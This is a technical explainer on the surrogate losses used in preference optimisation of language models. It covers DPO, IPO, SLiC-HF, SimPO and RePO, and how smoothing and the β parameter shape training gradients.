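# Surrogate losses for preference optimisation and how smoothing changes training gradients

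## Preference pairs, log-probability margins and the loss that counts mistakes

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. For each prompt, a rater, usually a person and sometimes another model, picks the better of two responses. Training then adjusts the model to favour the picked response over the other. Developers use it late in training, once the model can write fluent text and follow instructions, partly because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a very good one. The best-known method is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

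The obvious measure of success is the number of pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, cannot minimise this count, so preference methods minimise a more tractable function called a surrogate loss. The choice of surrogate affects how strongly each pair changes the model during training. Understanding this effect requires a definition of "ranking a pair", which can mean at least two things for a language model.

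### How a model scores a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers get unmanageably tiny, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

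log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here π is the model, often called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. No term in the sum exceeds zero, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. A log-probability of −42, which corresponds to a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, is ordinary for a response of sixty tokens with a typical probability of one half each. Differences are easier to interpret than totals. If one response's log-probability is 2 higher than another's, the model is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to produce it.

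A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, the chosen one y_w and the rejected one y_l (for "win" and "loss"). Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, one of the datasets Rafailov and colleagues used, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written responses and a label for the one a person preferred. Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that most datasets rely on a single rater per pair or publish only the aggregated verdict, so the labels show which response won but rarely whether it won narrowly.

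### The Bradley–Terry model

To draw more than a bare verdict out of these labels, most methods assume something about how raters choose. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response has a true reward r*(x, y) that nobody observes, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(Δ*), where Δ* = r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l) and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

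Here σ is the logistic function and Δ* is the latent reward gap. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Under this model, even careful raters sometimes prefer the worse response, most often when the two are close in quality. Only reward differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt doesn't change the probabilities, a property that the derivation of DPO depends on.

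Real preferences may not behave like this. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that they do exactly when the log-odds of the comparisons sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so A leads C by 2 and must win 88% of the time. If raters in fact prefer A to C only 80% of the time, no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages, even though the order A, B, C is consistent. A larger network does not help, because the problem comes from giving each response a single score. Certain preferences are also a problem because a response that always wins needs an infinite reward gap, as Azar, Rowland and colleagues note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024).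 A pair with only one recorded verdict looks certain even if the true figure is 80%.

### From a penalised reward to a margin

DPO grew out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model r on the preference pairs and then train the language model to produce responses with high reward. Left alone, the second stage goes astray: the language model drifts towards odd text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapses onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. This is normally the model as it stood before preference training, and it stays fixed throughout. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

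J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses that π itself produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The factor β sets the price of departing from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution, and a short proof in the appendix by Azar and colleagues shows why. Divide J by β and gather everything under one average:

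J(π) / β = E[ log ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x) ) ]

The numerator is almost a probability distribution, except that over all responses it sums to some number Z(x) instead of to 1. Dividing by Z(x) repairs that and defines

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With this definition the objective becomes J(π)/β = log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal model. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal model makes the better one about 7.4 times as likely as the other when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

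Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every response that the model could write. The way round it is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it disappears once one reward is subtracted from another:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β [ log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] = βρ

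The term in brackets, ρ, is the relative margin. It is the change in the chosen response's log-probability from the reference model minus the same change for the rejected response.

RLHF trains a model to maximise a learned reward. Rafailov and colleagues instead treat the model in training as if it were already optimal for some reward, and compute that reward from its probabilities as β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), the implicit reward. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives σ(βρ) as the predicted probability that the chosen response wins, where βρ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded preferences under this prediction. This removes the separate reward model and the computationally intensive step of generating new responses during training. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function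 matches some implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt, so the change of variables loses no generality.

The logistic function enters only at the last step, through Bradley–Terry. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this to turn any loss on a difference of rewards into a loss on the language model, by replacing the difference with βρ. This scaled margin, z = βρ, is the input to the surrogate.

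### Two margins that can disagree

A simpler way to check a pair is to ask which response the model is more likely to write. That gives the raw margin m, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The relative margin ρ is m minus the same difference under the reference model. The two need not have the same sign, as this pair shows:

| Log-probability | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
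|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | −42 | −40 | m = −2 |
| Reference model | −43 | −40.5 | −2.5 |
| Change since the start | +1 | +0.5 | ρ = +0.5 |

Both responses have become more likely, the chosen one by a larger factor, so the pair is correctly ranked by the relative margin ρ. It is still misranked by the raw margin m, because the model in training is about seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, down from about twelve times for the reference model. The opposite can also happen. If the reference model heavily favours the chosen response and training reduces that lead without eliminating it, m stays positive while ρ is negative.

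Each margin has its own accuracy measure. Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs with the right raw order "ranking accuracy" and the share with a positive ρ "reward accuracy". They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive text sampled from the model, not from its ratio to a reference. Wills and colleagues study reward accuracy, which they call "contextual preference accuracy", because DPO's loss trains the sign of ρ. They caution that ρ can be positive while both responses lose probability. Ranking accuracy is the better measure of what a deployed model will write, while ρ is the right quantity for understanding DPO's training signal. The gap between the two measures matters a good deal in trained models.

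Methods differ in which margin they use. DPO uses ρ, and so does IPO, the method that Azar and colleagues propose as a remedy for DPO's overfitting. Three others leave the reference model out of the margin and work with the model's own log-probabilities:

- SLiC-HF, from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, compares the totals for the two whole responses, which is m as defined above. A second term in the loss, which rewards the model for reproducing a target text, keeps it near its starting point.
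- RRHF, from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, divides each total by the number of tokens first, and adds ordinary training on the best response.
- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also uses the average per token. It has no explicit term to hold the model in place and relies on a small learning rate and varied data.

Tang and colleagues list SLiC as a loss on βρ, which fits their general scheme but departs from the original method.

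Dividing by length can again change which response ranks higher. If the chosen response in the table has 60 tokens and the rejected one 50, their average log-probabilities are −0.70 and −0.80, so the chosen response now leads. Meng and colleagues argue for the average because totals tend to be lower for longer responses. When the chosen response is the longer one, the model has to inflate the probability of long text to put it ahead. In their experiments, removing the division led to longer and worse responses. They also argue that the average is close to the quantity that guides generation. That holds for beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and ranks them, often by their average. The argument is less convincing for ordinary sampling, which produces a response with the probability given by the total, and Chen and colleagues remark that nobody quite knows how to sample from the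 length-normalised version.

Despite these differences, the methods share a template. Gaikwad (2025) compared 33 of them in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* and writes the pairwise ones as a loss applied to the difference between the two responses' scores.

### Why gradient descent cannot count mistakes

The most direct loss is the indicator loss, or 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the margin is negative and 0 if it is positive. Its average over the data is the share of misranked pairs. The value of β does not affect this loss, because multiplying a margin by a positive number does not change its sign.

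Gradient descent works by computing, for every parameter of the model, how the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly, and then moving all of them a little way downhill. For a loss φ applied to a margin z, the chain rule splits this into two factors:

gradient of φ(z) = φ′(z) × gradient of z

The second factor poses no difficulty, because log-probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters. The first is the slope of the loss, and the indicator loss is flat on both sides of zero. Judged by its raw margin of −2, the pair above has a loss of 1. A training step that raised the margin to −1.9 would be an improvement, but the loss would still be 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and the optimiser does not take the step. The same holds for margins of −0.01 and −30. Over a thousand pairs, the share of mistakes falls in drops of a tenth of a percentage point and is flat between them, so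 its slope gives no information about where the next drop is.

The indicator loss is flat everywhere except at ρ = 0, where it jumps and its slope is undefined. DPO and IPO start training at this point because the model begins as a copy of the reference model. Every ratio π/π_ref therefore equals 1, its logarithm equals 0, and ρ = 0 for every pair in the dataset.

The number of mistakes the untrained copy makes depends on how ties are counted. Wills and colleagues give half credit for a tie, which puts the copy's accuracy at 50%. Chen and colleagues count ties as correct in their ranking accuracy, and the same rule applied to ρ would put it at 100%. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) awards a tie to whichever response comes first in the record, so the copy's accuracy would depend on the order of the responses. Even the smallest first training step then moves each pair's margin to one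 side of zero or the other, where the loss is flat again. Methods that use the raw margin avoid the pile-up at zero, but this doesn't help because the loss is also flat where their pairs start, as it is for the example pair at m = −2.5.

Mohri and Zhong describe the indicator loss as non-convex and discontinuous, and direct minimisation of it as intractable. The same difficulty arises in all binary classification, including preference training, where the input is a prompt with two responses and the label identifies the winner. Tang and colleagues adopt the standard remedy, replacing the indicator with a convex function that has a useful gradient. They require this function to be decreasing at zero, φ′(0) < 0, so that training can move a model that starts as a copy of its reference, where the margin is zero.

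## Ways of smoothing the mistake-counting loss

One way to replace the indicator loss is to use a convex function. Another is to average the indicator over random noise, which turns its step into a slope. A third is to use the logarithm of a probability, which gives DPO's logistic loss. These methods are easy to confuse because the logistic function σ appears in all of them, but they produce losses of different shapes, and sharpening them has different effects.

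### Averaging the count over random noise

Take a pair with scaled margin z, add a random number to z and check whether the result is negative. One check still returns 0 or 1, but the average over many draws is a probability that changes smoothly with z. Write the random number as τε, where ε follows a fixed distribution symmetric around zero and τ sets the width of the smoothing. The average is then

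P(z + τε < 0) = F(−z/τ)

where F(t) is the probability that ε falls below t. Each distribution gives its own loss:

| Noise ε | Smoothed indicator | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | σ(−z/τ) | Sigmoid loss |
| Standard normal, with distribution function Φ | 1 − Φ(z/τ) | Probit loss |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | Straight line from 1 at z = −τ to 0 at z = τ, flat outside | Ramp loss |

With logistic noise and τ = 1, a correctly ranked pair with margin z = 1 has a loss of 0.27, because 27% of noise draws make its margin negative. A misranked pair with z = −1 has a loss of 0.73. Summed over a dataset, the loss is the expected number of mistakes after adding noise to every margin.

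*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) studies all three losses in ordinary classification. It defines them directly by formula, rather than by averaging over noise, and uses a steepness parameter equal to 1/τ. Its ramp falls from 2 to 0, so it is twice the version above. None of the three losses is convex, and no other choice of noise would make them convex, because an averaged indicator always stays between 0 and 1, and a convex function bounded on the whole real line must be constant.

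*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) derives the sigmoid loss for language models from a model of raters that differs from Bradley–Terry. The better response wins with a fixed probability 1/(1 + q), however much better it is, where q lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the prompt. If q = 0.25, the better response wins 80% of the time. For each prompt, the likelihood of a recorded verdict can therefore take only two values, and its negative logarithm is the indicator loss multiplied by −log q, plus a constant. Maximising likelihood under this model is equivalent to minimising the count of mistakes, weighted by prompt.

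The count still has no usable gradient, so Tang and Feng replace the indicator with σ(−z), which has one. They estimate −log q from how concentrated the model's next-token predictions are. They also see it as an advantage that a correctly ranked pair with a small margin still has some loss, so training continues to widen the margin. That may well be useful, but it does not follow from their model of raters, in which only the order of the two responses matters.

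### Taking the logarithm of a smoothed probability

The logistic loss also starts from noise, this time in the rater's judgement. Suppose a rater perceives the latent reward gap Δ* with a random error and picks whichever response seems better. If the error is logistic, this gives the Bradley–Terry probability σ(Δ*). DPO puts its scaled margin z in the place of Δ* and takes the negative logarithm:

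−log σ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z))

The loss contains a logarithm because the probability of a dataset of independent verdicts is a product, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum with one term per pair. Other error distributions give other losses of the same type. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the general form as −log F(βρ). Normal errors give −log Φ(βρ), which corresponds to a model of comparisons that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed before Bradley and Terry.

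Both the sigmoid loss and the logistic loss are therefore functions of the same probability p = σ(z). The sigmoid loss with τ = 1 is 1 − p, and the logistic loss is −log p. For a pair with a comfortable positive margin they nearly coincide, and for a bad mistake they are far apart:

| z | Sigmoid loss, 1 − p | Logistic loss, −log p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 3.049 |
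| −10 | 1.000 | 10.000 |

The gradient weight of a loss is its slope with the sign reversed. For the logistic loss, this weight is σ(−z), which is the same function as the sigmoid loss. It is a smoothed indicator of a mistake, close to 1 when the model clearly misranks a pair and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

The sigmoid loss has the gradient weight σ(z)σ(−z), which peaks at z = 0 and fades in both directions. The slope of the indicator is zero everywhere except for an infinitely narrow spike at the ranking boundary, and smoothing widens this spike. Gradient descent on the sigmoid loss therefore pushes mainly the pairs whose order is close to changing, whereas on the logistic loss it keeps pushing a pair for as long as the model ranks it wrongly.

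### Drawing a convex curve above the step

The third construction replaces the indicator with any convex curve that is never below it, and requires no noise or model of raters. The simplest such curve is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which is 1 at the ranking boundary, rises linearly as the margin gets worse, and reaches zero at z = 1. Because the curve is never below the indicator, its average over a dataset is an upper bound on the fraction of pairs the model misranks. For example, if the average hinge loss is 0.1, the model misranks at most 10% of the pairs.

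The logistic loss almost fits this description. It equals log 2 ≈ 0.69 at z = 0, so it is below the step for margins between about −0.54 and 0. Dividing it by log 2 raises it to 1 at z = 0 and puts it above the step everywhere. Tang and colleagues plot it in this form next to the hinge loss and IPO's squared loss. They also list losses that had no counterpart in preference optimisation at the time, such as the exponential loss exp(−z). Their list of convex losses wrongly includes the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(z))², which cannot be convex because it is the square of the sigmoid loss and therefore bounded.

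Convexity matters most for models whose scores are linear in their parameters, because every local minimum of the training loss is then a global minimum. A language model's log-probabilities are not linear in its parameters, so its training problem is non-convex whichever surrogate it uses. A convex surrogate is still useful because its slope never gets flatter as the margin gets worse, so a badly misranked pair always receives at least as much weight as a slightly misranked one.

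Smooth replacements for the 0-1 loss are much older than language models. Support vector machines, which Boser and colleagues introduced in 1992 and Cortes and Vapnik extended in 1995, use the hinge loss. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and AdaBoost uses the exponential loss. Learning to rank, the field behind search engines, applied the same replacement to pairs. RankNet, which Chris Burges and colleagues published in 2005, trained a neural network on pairs of search results with the logistic loss on the difference between their scores, so it differs from DPO mainly in where the scores come from. Tang and Feng cite work on search metrics from 2010 and 2019 for replacing the step with a sigmoid. Such replacements are now routine. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to rank candidate designs for molecules and materials,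 and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a choice of logistic, exponential or squared hinge loss in place of its own step function.

### The width of the smoothing

The width τ decides how closely the sigmoid loss resembles the count of mistakes. As τ shrinks, the loss at every margin other than zero approaches 0 or 1. At exactly zero it remains 0.5. The gradient weight is

w(z) = (1/τ) σ(z/τ) σ(−z/τ)

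and the area under this curve is always 1, because the loss falls by 1 in total as z goes from very negative to very positive. A smaller τ therefore concentrates the same total weight on a narrower range of margins:

| z (either sign) | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.000000000001 |

At τ = 1, 90% of the area lies between margins of −2.9 and 2.9. At τ = 0.1, it lies between −0.29 and 0.29, and a pair outside that range has almost no influence on training. The sharper loss is closer to the mistake-counting loss, but it keeps most of that loss's defect, which is that most pairs give almost no signal.

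This trade-off is awkward for methods that compare the model with a reference. All their pairs start at the peak, z = 0, so a narrow sigmoid loss gives every pair a large weight at first. Early updates scatter the pairs to either side. Those that land on the wrong side, outside the narrow range, get almost no further correction of their own, and only updates for other pairs can bring them back.

### What β does in DPO

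The factor β, which scales the penalty for departing from the reference model in RLHF, also sets the sharpness of DPO's loss. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as the inverse temperature of a classifier, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that larger values make the logistic transition sharper. The smoothing width is 1/β in units of ρ.

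The logistic weight σ(−βρ) falls to 0.05 when βρ reaches about 2.9. With β = 1, that happens at ρ ≈ 2.9, when training has raised the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to 19 times their value under the reference model. With β = 0.1, it happens at ρ ≈ 29, when the odds have grown by a factor of about six trillion. A small β therefore keeps the weight on a pair from fading until much later and lets the model move much further from its reference, which is consistent with β's other role, where a small value means a weak penalty for moving away from the reference.

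Kruzhilov shows that DPO's loss depends on the weight of the KL penalty, λ, and the size of the raters' errors, s, only through their ratio β = λ/s. Doubling both leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot separate them. A developer who picks β = 0.1 could be assuming careful raters and a small KL penalty, or erratic raters and a larger one.

As a side effect, β also scales the size of every update, because by the chain rule the slope of DPO's loss with respect to ρ is −βσ(−βρ). At the start of training, where ρ = 0, the slope is −β/2. Kruzhilov tested the consequences by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, using plain stochastic gradient descent. Across values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01, the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2%. The model barely moved from the reference model at the smallest values of β,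 while the KL divergence reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and only 0.54 at β = 0.01. The usual reading of β would suggest that the final distance shrinks steadily as β grows.

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple stopping rule. Suppose updates to a pair become negligible once the size of the slope, βσ(−βρ), drops below some tolerance κ. Solving for the margin at which this happens gives

ρ = (1/β) log(β/κ − 1)

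When β is below 2κ, the slope is under the tolerance from the start, so training makes no progress. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6κ and declines as β increases further. The measured curve has this shape, but Kruzhilov estimated κ from the same runs, so the position of the peak is not an independent test.

Most developers will not see the effect because they train with Adam or a variant, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor such as β cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range for DPO. In the two runs for which Kruzhilov estimated this, the cancellation began to fail only around β = 0.00001 or below.

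Choosing β by the lowest loss is unsafe, because DPO's loss depends on β and ρ only through their product, so two runs can have the same loss and very different margins. In the same experiments, Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three. Their scores also differed by about 14 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's.

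### The limit of a very sharp logistic loss

Dividing DPO's loss by β removes the extra factor from the gradient and leaves the minimiser where it was. The result,

(1/β) log(1 + exp(−βρ)),

has the slope −σ(−βρ), so β now controls only the sharpness. For a negative ρ, the logarithm equals −βρ plus log(1 + exp(βρ)), a remainder of at most log 2. Division by β turns this into −ρ plus something that vanishes as β grows. For a positive ρ the whole expression vanishes. The limit is max(0, −ρ), a hinge with its corner at zero. Convergence is quick: at ρ = −1 the value is 1.313 for β = 1 and 1.000005 for β = 10. The weight tends to 1 for every misranked pair and to 0 for every correctly ranked one, so it becomes a switch.

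Sharpening therefore turns the sigmoid loss into the count of mistakes and removes its gradient. The rescaled logistic loss instead becomes the total amount by which the model misranks pairs, and it keeps a full-strength gradient on each mistake.

The limiting loss max(0, −ρ) has a flaw for DPO, because a copy of the reference model has ρ = 0 on every pair and so already achieves the minimum of zero. Adding a target margin γ fixes this by moving the corner right to ρ = γ. Training on the resulting loss, max(0, γ − ρ), increases the chosen response's lead ρ on each pair until it reaches γ, and then stops.

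### RePO: a threshold in place of the logistic weight

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea in *RePO*. They kept SimPO's margin M, the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, but replaced SimPO's logistic loss on β(M − γ) with max(0, γ − M). This removes β and leaves γ, which they set between 0 and 1, as the only setting specific to the loss. At γ = 0.4, a pair stops contributing once the typical token of the chosen response is about 1.5 times as probable as that of the rejected one.

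The RePO paper's main argument for the change is that RePO is SimPO's limit as β grows. SimPO's gradient weight is βσ(β(γ − M)). The σ factor approaches a step function at M = γ, but the β in front grows without bound, so the gradients do not converge, contrary to the paper's lemma. The proof relies on Adam's rescaling to handle this. Dividing the loss by β, as Kruzhilov does for DPO, gives the same limit for any optimiser.

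They also argue that the hinge is the best convex stand-in for the count of mistakes. For margins between −a and b, max(0, −M)/a is indeed the largest convex function that never exceeds the indicator, known as its convex envelope. They conclude that minimising the envelope minimises the count, which holds when some model ranks every pair correctly but can fail otherwise. Suppose one model misranks one pair by 5 and another misranks three pairs by 1 each. The first makes fewer mistakes, but the second has the lower hinge total, 3 against 5. Because the envelope never exceeds the indicator, it also gives no upper bound on the number of mistakes, unlike the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z).

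The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. When Wu and colleagues raised SimPO's β from 1 to 10, its results on AlpacaEval 2 improved and then levelled off near RePO's. In a RePO run with γ = 0.4, the share of pairs above the threshold, and so without any gradient, rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400 of 467. Dropping about half the pairs did no visible harm. The choice of γ mattered a good deal: results improved as it rose, then declined as training pushed the margins too far apart. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length, because judges tend to favour long answers:

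| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | DPO | SLiC-HF | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2 | 26.9 | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, pairs ranked by a stronger reward model | 48.2 | 33.9 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 24.1 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.4 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.6 |

SimPO is the most informative comparison because it uses the same margin as RePO but a different loss. RePO leads by 0.2 to 2.9 points. On raw win rates, the lead is about 1.5 points in three of the four settings, which is roughly the standard error that Tang and Feng report for that measure on the same benchmark. SLiC-HF also uses a hinge loss and does far worse than RePO, so the hinge alone cannot explain RePO's scores. SLiC-HF's use of total log-probabilities, or the second term in its loss, could matter more than the hinge.

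Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid, RePO++, which keeps the logistic weight for pairs below the threshold and sets it to zero for pairs above. Pairs far below the threshold therefore get up to twice the weight of pairs just below it. They tested the plain threshold and the hybrid as additions to both DPO and SimPO, with two base models and three measures each. They describe the hybrid as superior in most cases, but in their results it beats the plain threshold in six of the twelve comparisons and loses in the other six.

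## How each surrogate weights the training gradient

For a given preference pair, every surrogate loss on the scaled margin z = βρ moves the model along the same line. The losses differ in how far they move it, and in a few cases in whether they move it forwards or backwards. This follows from the chain rule. The reference model is fixed, so ρ changes only through the two log-probabilities under the model in training, and for any surrogate φ

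∇φ(βρ) = −β · w(βρ) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)], where w(z) = −φ′(z)

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to all the model's parameters. The term in square brackets is the direction that increases the chosen response's lead over the rejected one fastest. It depends on the two responses and the current model but not on φ, so the surrogate affects the gradient only through the gradient weight w. A small gradient-descent step on one pair widens the chosen response's lead if w is positive, narrows it if w is negative, and does nothing if w is zero.

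In a dataset of thousands of pairs, an update that helps one pair often hurts another, and the weights w determine which one it helps. If there were only one pair, w would only set the size of the step.

### The weights side by side

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), the framework of Tang and colleagues, covers all the losses below except the sigmoid loss. The last four columns give the weight at four margins, from a badly misranked pair (z = −3) to a pair ranked correctly by a wide margin (z = 3).

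| Surrogate and method | φ(z) | w(z) | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | σ(−z) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 below z = 1, 0 above | 1 | 1 | corner | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 2(1 − z) | 8 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | exp(−z) | 20.1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 2 max(0, 1 − z) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
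| Sigmoid (Tang and Feng) | σ(−z) | σ(z)σ(−z) | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.045 |
| Savage | σ(−z)² | 2σ(z)σ(−z)² | 0.086 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.004 |

The comparison that matters is along each row, since Adam largely cancels any constant factor between rows.

Suppose two pairs with gradients of similar size pull the model in opposite directions, one misranked at z = −3 and the other correctly ranked at z = 1. The misranked pair gets 3.5 times the weight of the correctly ranked one under the logistic loss, and 55 times under the exponential loss. Under the sigmoid loss, the correctly ranked pair gets 4.4 times the weight of the misranked one, so the same data can move the same starting model in the opposite direction.

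The sigmoid and Savage losses are not convex, so they can give a worse mistake less weight than a milder one. The sigmoid weight peaks at z = 0, which is why some methods favour comparisons with similar rewards. The Savage weight peaks at z = −ln 2 ≈ −0.69, where it reaches 8/27 ≈ 0.30. The Savage loss is convex only to the right of that point.

The squared loss is the only one in the table whose weight turns negative. A pair at z = 3 is already ordered correctly with a comfortable lead, but IPO pushes its margin down twice as strongly as it pushes up the margin of a pair at z = 0. The hinge loss gives such a pair zero weight. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment (2025)* estimates how much one training pair affects the loss on a set of validation pairs, and derives that with the hinge loss this estimate is exactly zero for any pair already past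 the target margin.

"SLiC" now often means a plain hinge loss on βρ rather than the original SLiC-HF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes SLiC as the "hinge" option for DPO training in the open-source library TRL. IPO's β has two conventions. Azar and colleagues write the loss as (ρ − 1/(2β))², while the table uses (βρ − 1)². At β = 0.1, the first has its minimum at a lead of 5 and the second at a lead of 10.

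### Close to the reference model

DPO and IPO start training at z = 0, so the shape of φ around that point governs the first updates. Tang and colleagues expand the loss there:

φ(βρ) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0)βρ + ½φ″(0)β²ρ²

The second term, which Tang and colleagues call the preference-optimisation term, falls as the chosen response's lead grows, because φ′(0) is negative. If φ″(0) is positive, the third term grows with the square of ρ, whichever response has gained, so minimising it pulls the model back towards the reference. They call this term offline regularisation because it is computed on a fixed dataset.

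Completing the square turns the approximation into a squared loss with β multiplied by |φ″(0)/φ′(0)|. Near the reference model, every smooth loss with a positive second derivative therefore behaves like IPO at some value of β. The ratio is the initial rate at which the weight falls as z increases, as a fraction of the weight at z = 0. It equals 1 for the squared, truncated quadratic and exponential losses, and 1/2 for the logistic and Savage losses. It is 0 for the sigmoid loss, because that loss's weight peaks at z = 0. At z = 0.1, the weight has fallen by 10% for the squared loss, 5% for the logistic loss and only 0.25% for the sigmoid loss.

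The approximation soon fails. For the logistic loss, it gives a weight of 0 at z = 2, where the true weight is still 0.12. It also misses the hinge loss's corner at z = 1. The hinge loss has a ratio of 0 at the start, like the sigmoid loss, because its weight stays at 1 until that corner, but the weight then drops to 0. Predicting how far a model will drift therefore requires looking at large margins too.

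Tang and colleagues sort the losses into two groups. Under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the weight on a correctly ranked pair shrinks as its margin z grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin, ever more slowly. In the second group, the hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop widening the margin at z = 1, and the squared loss narrows it beyond that point. At the same β, these three losses should keep the model closer to its reference.

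"Nearer" here refers to the margins in the dataset, and smaller margins don't guarantee a small KL divergence. The gradient of the KL divergence is proportional to the gradient of the squared penalty only if both responses in every pair come from the model in training. Responses in a preference dataset usually come from elsewhere. Tang and colleagues construct a toy example in which the model is a mixture of three bell curves, shifted sideways from the reference by an adjustable amount. The squared penalty has several minima, some far from zero shift, so descending it need not reduce the KL divergence.

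For language models trained on summaries, the KL divergence and the squared penalty rose together as long as β was large and the model stayed close to its reference. Under those conditions, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. With a small β, this relation no longer held.

### Preferences that look certain

Azar and colleagues designed IPO around a weakness of DPO that appears when one response always, or nearly always, wins. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) restates the general objective behind their argument:

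maximise E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The model in training produces y, a fixed source produces the comparison response y′, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Setting Ψ(q) to the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), gives RLHF and DPO, while setting Ψ(q) = q gives IPO.

The log-odds are 4.6 for a response that wins 99% of the time, 9.2 for one that wins 99.99%, and infinite for one that always wins. No finite penalty can offset an infinite gain, so the KL term loses its effect whatever β is. IPO's gain, by contrast, can't exceed 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's optimum depends on the source of y′ as well as on the reference model.

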